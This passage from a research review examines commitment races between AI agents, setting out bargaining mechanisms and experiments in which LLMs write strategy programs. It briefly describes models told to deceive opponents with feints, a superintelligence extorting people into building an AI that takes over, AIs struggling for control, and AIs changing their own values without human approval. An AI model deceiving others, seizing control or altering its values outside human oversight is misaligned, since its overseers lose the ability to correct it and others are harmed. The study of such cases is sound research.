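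Macé and colleagues do not say how an agent should set its prior each time its awareness grows, or what it should do if it discovers better principles for setting priors. They set aside uncertainty about calculations, which is central to commitment races. They also note that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to become closed-minded, for example because other agents could predict a fixed policy more easily, which would make it a more effective commitment. If agents became closed-minded, the commitment race could restart.

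*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) continues to defend the approach. It begins with a repeated counterfactual mugging based on a single coin toss, which clearly shows the drawback of never revising one's prior. An agent that initially gave tails an even chance could keep paying long after seeing that the coin landed heads.

### Ignoring observations but not calculations

One of Soto's readers suggested that an agent could compromise by being updateless about what it observes but always using the results of its own calculations. It would pay the mugger who tossed a coin but not the one who used a digit of pi, at least if it had worked out the digit. The reader thought this loss was acceptable because such cases are probably rare and the agent would never be penalised for thinking clearly.

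Soto objected that philosophers have long disputed whether there is a sharp line between facts that an agent observes and facts that it can work out and, more importantly, that other agents might not adopt the same rule. Suppose A uses all its calculations, while B stops thinking early and commits to demanding 70 out of 100. If A later works out B's demand from B's code and yields because a fight would be worse, B has won the race. The compromise works well among agents that all adopt it. It also works well if A refuses unfair demands often enough, but then much of the benefit comes from the refusals. Kokotajlo thought it plausible that being updateless only about observations would make the problem less serious, though he could not say exactly why.

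### A claim that the problem is easy

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) was more optimistic about artificial superintelligence (ASI), arguing that agents are under little time pressure. On this view, an agent learns of another's commitment only by simulating that agent, so it can think for as long as it likes about what to demand and commit before it runs the simulation.

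This resembles a driver in Chicken who puts on a blindfold so that the other driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. But two blindfolded drivers must still decide whether to swerve, and they can crash. The post therefore also proposed a way to limit the damage when demands overlap.

Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each would destroy whatever the other took above 49%, then destroy a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share fell short of 51. If *x* is what each finally keeps, then

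*x* = 49 − (51 − *x*)/2,

so both end up with 47%. The extra punishment is there to discourage greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in case the other had asked for only 30%, knowing that it would otherwise still keep 49%.

Under the same formula, the total loss is three times the overlap between the demands. If each side demands 55%, they destroy 30% of the pie, and if each demands two thirds, they destroy all of it. The scheme works well only if the two sides already have similar ideas about what is fair, which is likely for superintelligent agents, according to the post.

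On 13 April 2025, a day after the post appeared, its author gave the solution a 75% chance of working, having realised that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough for a threat to influence it. By 16 April, the author had found a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to anyone who had irrevocably committed to an ultimatum before knowing about the exception. The exception would help the agent avoid fights and would not seem to encourage ultimatums, because nobody who knew about it could benefit from it. But if many agents reasoned this way, those that blindly committed to harsh ultimatums would win, and the commitment race would return.

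The escape clause that the Center on Long-Term Risk considered had a simpler weakness, since an opponent that knew about it could deliberately exploit it. In the 2025 version, an opponent can profit without knowing about the exception. The author still thought the punishment scheme might prevent a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* offered another reason such races might end fairly. Refusing an ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to issue it, even if the agent can no longer change its mind. If most agents that seem unable to negotiate were once able to, and made themselves that way to get a larger share, others will learn to refuse them. The post's author came to think this might be the better explanation, but it requires the refusals to influence agents that committed without simulating anyone. The author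 thought this was possible if even simple agents could imagine parts of how a more complex one decides, but was less certain than before that the races end fairly. A year later, the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda still treated incompatible commitments between AIs as a serious danger.

### Does coordination get easier as agents become more capable?

Soto thinks we can't assume that superintelligences would escape commitment races just because they might solve many other problems that people find impossible. Greater capability helps with tasks whose difficulty stays the same as the agent improves, such as beating a human at Go, but not with beating a copy of oneself, because the copy improves too. More capable agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a slightly larger share for themselves. Soto accepts that their ability to coordinate might grow faster than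 their ability to gain an advantage, but says that this is a further assumption. He thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would coordinate easily and share the same degree of updatelessness.

The comparison with Go overstates the difficulty in one respect, because only one Go player can win, whereas bargainers share an interest in avoiding a fight. Copies of an agent might also bargain unusually easily, since they share a prior. The comparison is more persuasive for capable agents that started with different priors and must agree on a division.

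Kokotajlo later doubted that any simple decision theory would perform well among many different agents that learn about each other and make commitments over a long period. He thought a wise person with good tools might do better. He also suggested constraining an ordinary expected-utility maximiser so that it never does anything it recognises as giving in to exploitation. Alternatively, an agent could keep learning about bargaining in general while putting off detailed thought about what particular rivals might commit to.

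A critic replied that such a constraint protects an agent only if would-be exploiters notice it and adapt. Kokotajlo partly agreed. Nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in, but an opponent that is already committed can still hurt it. He still expected AIs to cooperate better than humans do, partly because real agents would start out with learned or evolved defences against bullies. If enough agents resist, bullying leads to damaging fights, so fewer agents have a reason to try it.

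Wei Dai, who formulated updateless decision theory, was less confident. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without making much progress, and suspected that the solution might be a messy mixture of racing and cooperation. He also pointed out that AIs that learned to bargain from people, or deferred to them, might bargain no better than people, who often give in to threats. Kokotajlo answered that most people would pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping is fairly rare because governments suppress it. Dai thought that exploitation by a superintelligence could be much worse than exploitation by people, who usually need to keep their victims alive and working. A superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI that shared its goals and let that AI take over. Governments can suppress kidnapping because they are much stronger than kidnappers, but there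 may be no authority that much stronger than the parties to a commitment race.

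## Which arrangements limit the damage, and what have tests shown?

Parties with no stronger authority above them can still word their commitments so that a clash does less harm. Most proposals use conditional commitments, in which an agent commits to an action that depends on what the others have committed to do.

### Commitments that depend on each other

The economist Ludovic Renou studied a simpler kind of commitment in 2009. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes his commitment games in two stages: each player first rules out some of its own actions, and then everyone chooses from the actions they have left. Ruling out actions can help when one player's threat is all that stops another from cooperating.

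Neither player gains by giving up an option in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 3 and the other loses nothing. B does best by defecting whichever option A rules out, so A loses 3 if it rules out defecting. If it rules out cooperating, it loses 2, the same as if it had kept both options.

In 2010, Adam Kalai and three co-authors studied commitments that depend on the other player's commitment. A can bind itself to cooperate if B has made the matching commitment, and to defect otherwise. B loses 1 by matching and at least 2 by doing anything else, so it matches. Under their commitment folk theorem, if players have a rich enough set of conditional commitments, any outcome they could bring about together can be an equilibrium, provided each gets at least what it could secure alone.

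Conditional commitments can be circular, since A's action may depend on B's while B's depends on A's. Moshe Tennenholtz's "Program Equilibrium" (2004) describes one way around this, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code before choosing an action. A program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise, doesn't have to predict what the other will do. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one. But two programs that differ only in a comment would both defect, even though the players wanted the same thing.

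A bigger difficulty in bargaining is that the folk theorem allows too many outcomes. As in the Nash demand game, any division of a pie that gives both parties at least what they expect from a fight can be an equilibrium. If A submits a program that accepts only a 70:30 split and B submits one that accepts only 30:70, they fight, even though each program would have reached a deal with one that accepted the same split.

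The players also cannot always agree on a compromise beforehand. In Chicken, a driver who expects the other to swerve would do worse by agreeing to a coin toss over who swerves, even though the toss looks fair. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that a driver has a reason to claim to expect this even if they don't.

### Why a promise to back down invites a demand

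If a party tries to limit the damage by withdrawing its demand when the other's conflicts with it, it gives the other party a reason to make a conflicting demand, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's escape clause showed. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example of how two cautious parties can end up with nothing as a result.

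Two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting. The first person values slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, and the second values them the other way round. Both value slot 3 at 1, and both get nothing if the assistants choose different slots. Each person suspects that the other's assistant will give way to an assistant that always insists on its favourite slot, but will insist on its own favourite against any other assistant.

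Always insisting is worth 3 against such an assistant, while accepting the other's favourite is worth 1 against any assistant that asks for it. If the other assistant will either give way like this or never give way, insisting is better whenever the chance that it gives way is above one third. If both people think the chance is that high, both send stubborn assistants and the meeting never happens. Being able to read each other's code doesn't help, because each person chose a program before seeing the other's.

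### Revealing strength only to a safe counterpart

In the pie examples, a commitment to be tough only if one turned out to be strong avoided fights, but only when the other side could verify who was stronger. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers agents that can prove their strength but may have good reasons not to.

Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. Country 2 would win 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, so war is worth 60 to a strong Country 2 and 20 to a weak one. Country 2 knows its own strength, but Country 1 thinks there is a one in four chance that Country 2 is strong. Country 1 does best by offering 20, which a weak opponent accepts and a strong one refuses. They therefore go to war one time in four.

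A strong Country 2 could invite inspectors to prove its strength. Ordinarily, when countries can prove their strength, they are all encouraged to do so, because one that refused inspection would look weak. But here the inspectors would also discover a weak point in Country 2's defences. If Country 2 would lose another 25 from a surprise attack on that weak point, inviting inspectors and then accepting 60 would leave it with 35, less than it expects from war.

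Conditional disclosure solves the problem. Country 2 can commit to admitting the inspectors only if Country 1 has already committed not to attack the weak point and to offer a strong opponent 70. When Country 2 is strong, it then gets 70 instead of 60, and Country 1 gets 30 instead of the 20 it could expect from war. Country 1 still offers a weak opponent 20.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for commitments of this kind. Any outcome the players could bring about together, including any efficient one, can be an equilibrium as long as each player, knowing only its own private information, expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it. Without conditional disclosure, the outcome must also give no player a reason to lie about its private information, as in a 2013 result by Françoise Forges. This extra requirement can make efficiency impossible.

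The theorem assumes that:

- All players start with the same probabilities for everyone's private information.
- Players can prove what they disclose and cannot fake it.
- They submit their commitments simultaneously, and each commitment can respond to the others.
- They can coordinate using a trustworthy random signal.
- They can withhold information from anyone who departs from the agreed commitments, and punish them.

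These assumptions describe very transparent agents, and DiGiovanni and Clifton present the result as an upper limit on cooperation rather than something current systems could do. The players don't know each other's strength, but each learns its own before choosing a commitment. The theorem therefore doesn't cover agents that commit before they know their own strength. Like other folk theorems, it also doesn't determine which of the many possible deals the players will choose.

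### Keeping the bargain but reducing the cost of failure

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to avoid the problem of choosing a deal. Their "safe Pareto improvement" is a change to how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, whatever their original strategies were. The agents need not agree on what is fair or on who would have won.

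Powell's idea of drawing lots instead of fighting is one such arrangement. In the first pie example, when A had a 3/4 chance of winning, war was worth 45 to A and 15 to B. Drawing lots with the same odds is worth 75 to A and 25 to B. If they draw lots only when they would otherwise have fought, neither has to change its demand.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main scheme, the parties send representatives to bargain for them and can jointly agree to change the representatives' goals. The guarantee depends on two assumptions: representatives never choose an action when another would be better whatever the opponent does, and they play games with the same strategic structure in the same way.

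A surrogate goal uses the same idea to make threats less harmful. Suppose B threatens to wreck A's factory unless A pays 20. The factory is worth 100 to A, and wrecking it would cost B 10. If A pays 70% of the time and B wrecks the factory otherwise, A loses 44 on average and B gains 11. Now suppose A changes its goals so that it minds losing a worthless statue as much as losing the factory, and gives in to threats against the statue just as often. If B can smash the statue for 5, it gains 12.5 on average by threatening the statue instead. By its original values, A now loses only the 14 it pays on average.

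A must be as likely to give in to a threat against the statue as to one against the factory. If A cared less about the statue, B would go back to threatening the factory. If A gave in more readily over the statue, it would encourage threats. B must also believe that A's goals have changed, which may be possible for software but is hard to arrange for people.

### Playing out the conflict on paper

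Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, looked for improvements that require less insight into how an agent makes decisions. Their main method is a token game. The players first commit to carrying out an agreed result for each combination of moves, then announce their moves without playing them. An outsider can check afterwards whether they carried out the agreed result, so courts or concern for reputation could enforce the deal.

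In one example, two countries dispute part of a seaway that has become navigable as ice melts. Each can claim the disputed part with its navy or by a diplomatic announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets a payoff of 5 and the other gets nothing. The countries could instead write "navy" or "announcement" on pieces of paper and turn them over together. If only one has written "navy", they hold a lottery for control of the entire seaway, which is worth more undivided. On average, the country that wrote "navy" still gets 5, but the other now gets 2.

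A version of Chicken from Sauerberg and Oesterheld's later paper shows why this need not change how tough the players are. The second player can also concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose this by default, because swerving is always better. But the players can commit to using this option and to making payments to each other afterwards.

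| What the players write | Payoffs if they play Chicken directly | Payoffs in the token game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both write "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first writes "dare" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second writes "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

When only the first player writes "dare", for example, the second concedes and the first pays the second 3. When both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash five times in twelve and otherwise both swerve. Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the players' incentives to dare don't change. If each would have dared one time in six in the original game, each still writes "dare" one time in six. They clash just as often, but each loses 2 in a clash instead of 9.

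This works because the players had not been using their most valuable option. If every possible agreement already divides all the available value, token games and payments between the players can't help, because nobody's share can rise without someone else's falling. Making only the crash less harmful would change the players' incentives, so they might play differently.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a way around this using an outside bettor. Suppose the players in the example cannot concede, so that any outcome except a crash is worth a total of 6. They agree that if both write "dare", they will avoid the crash but pay the bettor 24, sharing the loss so that each still ends up with −9. Daring is as risky as before, but the 24 goes to the bettor instead of being wasted. A bettor who thinks each player will dare one time in six would pay up to ⅔ in advance for this contract. The players split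 that money, which raises their combined average payoff from 5⅓ to 6.

The bettor profits when both players dare, so it must have no way to influence them. The players must also make no other commitments before they sell the contract, because they could raise its price by binding themselves to dare.

To see how often such methods help, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced improvements much more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. But payments made it harder to choose among the possible improvements, because the players could argue over who should get the money. Random payoffs are a poor model of bargaining over a fixed pie, where every agreement may already be efficient.

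### Renegotiating after a clash

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example of renegotiation between two AI systems that are bargaining over what a successor should value. A demands 50% of the influence and B demands 80%. By default, B would respond to a breakdown by triggering a doomsday device. If both systems submit renegotiation programs, the negotiation goes like this:

1. Each program checks whether the other is also a renegotiation program. If not, it acts on its original demand.
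2. If both are, they work out what would happen under the original demands. The demands add up to 130%, so the result would be doomsday.
3. Each program proposes something better for both than doomsday. Here, both propose that A and B each try to take over, but without any doomsday device.
4. If the proposals match, that is what happens. Otherwise, the programs carry out the original plan.

Neither system gives in. If full influence is worth 100 to each system, the struggle for control might be worth 30 and doomsday nothing. B then gets 30 by demanding 80% of the influence, whereas it would get 80 if A had promised to withdraw any conflicting demand.

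The result can still be bad. The systems struggle for control because both proposed it as an improvement, even though a peaceful settlement would be better for both if they could agree on one. Renegotiation reduces the damage from incompatible demands but does not make them compatible.

### When each agent would take part

An agent might not want to adopt an improvement even if every agent would benefit if all of them adopted it. The agent might worry, for example, that being willing to renegotiate would make it look weak. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore asked what an agent would have to believe to prefer renegotiation, given its expectations about the other agent's program.

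They found that agents will renegotiate if they are certain of not being punished for it and prefer renegotiation when it makes no difference to their expected payoff. To avoid punishing an agent for renegotiating, a counterpart that doesn't renegotiate must treat a renegotiation program just as it would treat the demand inside it. The agent then gets what it would have got anyway if the two programs fail to agree on an improvement, and at least as much if they do agree.

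A and B still have to propose the same improvement, and they may prefer different ones. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that each agent name a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other agent's set. If the sets overlap, the agents' programs use an agreed rule to pick an outcome from the overlap that cannot be improved for one agent without hurting the other. The agents gain nothing by fighting over the rule, because they can adjust their sets to get the same results under a different one.

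These programs guarantee each agent at least the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, lotteries between slots 1 and 2 are efficient, and the lowest payoff either person can get from such a lottery is 1. Two stubborn assistants that would have failed to arrange a meeting can therefore fall back on slot 3, which gives each person 1 instead of nothing.

Each agent can safely accept this fallback because it gives the other no more than the other would get by surrendering completely, so a stubborn opponent gains nothing by holding out for it. If the first person also offered to accept an even lottery between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each, the second person's assistant might refuse slot 1 in the hope of getting the lottery. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents can fail to improve on the fallback even if they can renegotiate repeatedly, so no higher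 payoff is guaranteed.

The result also requires agents to be certain that nobody will punish them for using these more flexible programs, and that adding the fallback to their own set won't make the other agent remove anything from its set. They must be able to read each other's code, recognise renegotiation programs, and know each other's payoffs. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that the method could extend to private information, but leave that to future work.

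The value of the guarantee depends on what a party would get by surrendering. Suppose two parties are dividing a pie of 100, neither can demand more than 80, and a clash leaves both with nothing. A party that surrenders would still get 20, so each is guaranteed at least 20. If a party could demand the whole pie, the other would get nothing by surrendering, so the guaranteed minimum would be zero. The guarantee would still protect both from outcomes worse than getting nothing, such as a war whose losses exceed the value of the prize.

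The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts some of the assumptions. An agent that refuses to renegotiate might bargain harder against agents that seem willing to renegotiate, even if it can't tell exactly what they will accept. If an agent always offers the fallback, its opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The organisation thinks making the offer conditional could solve the second problem, but it hasn't confirmed this formally.

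### Inflated demands

Agents may also demand more if they know that a clash will do less harm. In the example of the two AI systems, B might think there is an even chance that A will give in to a demand for 80, and that A will otherwise insist on 50. B can get 50 for certain by demanding 50. If a clash means doomsday, demanding 80 is worth only 40 to B on average, so B demands 50. If renegotiation turns doomsday into a struggle worth 30 to B, demanding 80 is worth 55 on average, so B demands 80.

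An A that insists on 50 would then get 30 instead of 50. It would have done better by refusing to renegotiate, even though renegotiation could not have hurt it if B's demand had stayed the same. The guarantee applies to each pair of original strategies, but the agents may choose different strategies when they know they can renegotiate.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands, and suggests two ways to define this condition. An agent's demand must not depend on whether its counterpart takes part or, in the second version, on whether the agent expects its counterpart to take part. The second version is harder to meet, because an agent that has long expected to use these methods might have made many earlier decisions differently.

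The order of decisions may therefore matter. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before it sets its demands will mind losing the statue, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If it sets its demands first, it knows that any threat carried out later will destroy only something it doesn't yet care about, so it is freer to demand more.

Another danger is that agents or their developers will make safe Pareto improvements impossible by committing too early. For example, developers might, for good safety reasons, strictly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. Developers could make an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached, but they would have to write it carefully. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements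 anyway, but is not confident enough to rely on it.

### Unequal shares stay unequal

All these methods are designed to preserve bargaining power. The Center on Long-Term Risk regards this as an advantage, because lowering one party's demands would make that party easier to exploit, and raising them would cause more conflict. But it also means they do nothing for a party in a weak bargaining position.

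Replacing the war with a draw gained B 10 and A 30, but A's average share was still three times B's. If B would have surrendered and accepted 20 out of 100, there would have been no war to replace, and B would still get 20. An early agreement to share power, like those Forethought considers, could make B better off at A's expense, but a safe Pareto improvement can't, because it must leave everyone at least as well off.

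### A delay before commitments bind

A protocol called Boomerang is meant to stop incompatible commitments from becoming final. The name comes from a version of Chicken in which the steering wheel comes back after a driver throws it out of the window, giving the driver one last chance to catch it.

The parties make their commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each one was published. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, and its maker can cancel it before then. Each party submits its final decision in a coded form that nobody else can read, and reveals it only after the deadline. Only the party that published later may make its decision depend on the other party's decision.

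For example, Alice commits to driving straight, and Bob does the same a second later, before seeing her commitment. Each loses 100 in a crash, a driver who swerves alone loses 20, and one who drives straight while the other swerves gains 10. During the delay, Bob sees that Alice was first. He can then decide to cancel his commitment unless she cancels hers. If she keeps hers, he loses 20 instead of 100, and if she cancels, he still gains 10. He would do worse by keeping his commitment regardless, unless he hoped to build a reputation for ruthlessness or expected Alice to back down for fear that he would keep it.

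An extra rule lets the parties look for something better than this hasty result. Alice can let her decision depend on a later offer from Bob. If Bob offers to stop, to call Alice the braver driver and to pay her 1, she gets 11 instead of 10 and he loses 1 instead of 20.

Agents still race to publish first despite the delay, and the winner keeps an advantage. A more serious weakness is that agents can bind themselves outside the system, where there is no delay. The protocol therefore works only if nearly everyone uses the system and penalises commitments made elsewhere, although penalising is a burden each party would prefer to leave to others.

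Agents could also get around the secrecy rule. Under the protocol, anyone who learns a final decision early can cancel the commitment, so nobody can use an early announcement as a threat. But Alice could announce that she will never back down and have a trusted agent send in her coded decision. If the agent is known to be reliable and keeps the code secret, Bob has reason to believe her but cannot cancel her commitment.

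Parties would be more willing to adopt Boomerang before they know which of them will have the advantage. A party that could already commit faster or more ruthlessly than the rest would have a reason to oppose it.

### Learning agents that can commit

Experiments with artificial agents have mostly tested whether commitments help them cooperate. Zhu and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which agents adjust their behaviour to earn more reward. In each step of a game, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The plan is binding only if every agent commits, and otherwise they all choose their actions freely.

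Their training method lets each agent take into account how its proposals affect the others' willingness to commit. They compared it with agents that learned independently, agents that could arrange payments by contract, and agents advised by a mediator that tried to maximise everyone's total reward. The main results were:

| Game | What Zhu and colleagues' agents learned | How the other methods did |
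| --- | --- | --- |
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma | Mutual cooperation, with a total payoff of −2 | Independent learners and contract users both defected, for a total of −4 |
| A 16-step game in which each agent gains by advancing but hurts the other more | To stay back, for a return of about 0 | None reliably learned to hold back |
| A 16-step game in which one agent can gain only if the other loses in that step | To take turns gaining 2 and losing 1 | Much lower returns |
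| Sharing the cost of a public good among 2, 3, 5 or 10 agents | Over 99% agreement on joint plans | No comparison reported |

*Most comparisons are averages over ten training runs.*

An advisory mediator came second in the prisoner's dilemma when it was free to maximise the total reward, but a more constrained version did not settle on either cooperation or defection. In the turn-taking game, agents could agree only if they could commit to several steps at once, because no single step benefited both. With these commitments, each agent earned 1 per pair of turns, or 8 over the whole game before discounting.

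Zhu and colleagues also found that their agents rejected a proposal under which they would cooperate while the other defected, so a stubborn partner could not easily exploit them. But every commitment needed everyone's consent, so no agent could make the kind of commitment that causes races, in which it binds itself to a demand and leaves the other to accept it. The experiments therefore support voluntary joint plans, but they don't show that agents would choose such plans if they could also make threats.

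An earlier negotiation experiment by Lewis and colleagues (2017), which DiGiovanni and Clifton cite, was less encouraging. Agents negotiated with people, and neither side knew everything about the other. An agent trained by reinforcement learning reached agreement less often than one trained to imitate people.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Language models can write programs, so researchers can test program equilibrium without relying on human programmers. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first checked whether the models could understand other players' code. They asked each model to predict whether each of 239 existing strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperated.

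The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden. It was still right 84% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with meaningless text, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies only to maximise their score, some to avoid deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to deceive it when this would help. The programs played the prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game in which taking the other player's coins hurts that player. After each of ten matches, the copies could read their opponent's last program and rewrite their own.

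Visible code did not make every model cooperative. Models told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they wrote programs that used feints, but they did not score much better than their opponents. Models told to cooperate often protected themselves with countermeasures and sometimes imitated the other program directly.

This setting favours learning to cooperate. A model that wrote a bad program could replace it before the next match, whereas an agent in a commitment race may be stuck with its first demand. The prisoner's dilemma also has an obvious cooperative outcome, so the models didn't have to agree on how to divide the gains. Being able to read code might even make a race worse if it helped each side notice sooner that the other would give in.

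There is much less evidence about safe Pareto improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk said in April 2026 that the current models it had tried were mostly poor at reasoning about them, even when given plenty of background material, though it described this evidence as anecdotal. It planned to test whether models endorse commitments that would rule out such improvements later.

None of these experiments had agents commit before they learned their own strength. Zhu and colleagues' agents could see the full state of the game before making proposals, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's models played games whose payoffs they knew. An experiment could test this case by letting agents either lock in a demand or wait, then revealing which of them is stronger. Varying how much the stronger agent loses by fighting would test whether agents hold back when a strong opponent would resist, and race to commit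 when even a strong opponent would give in.
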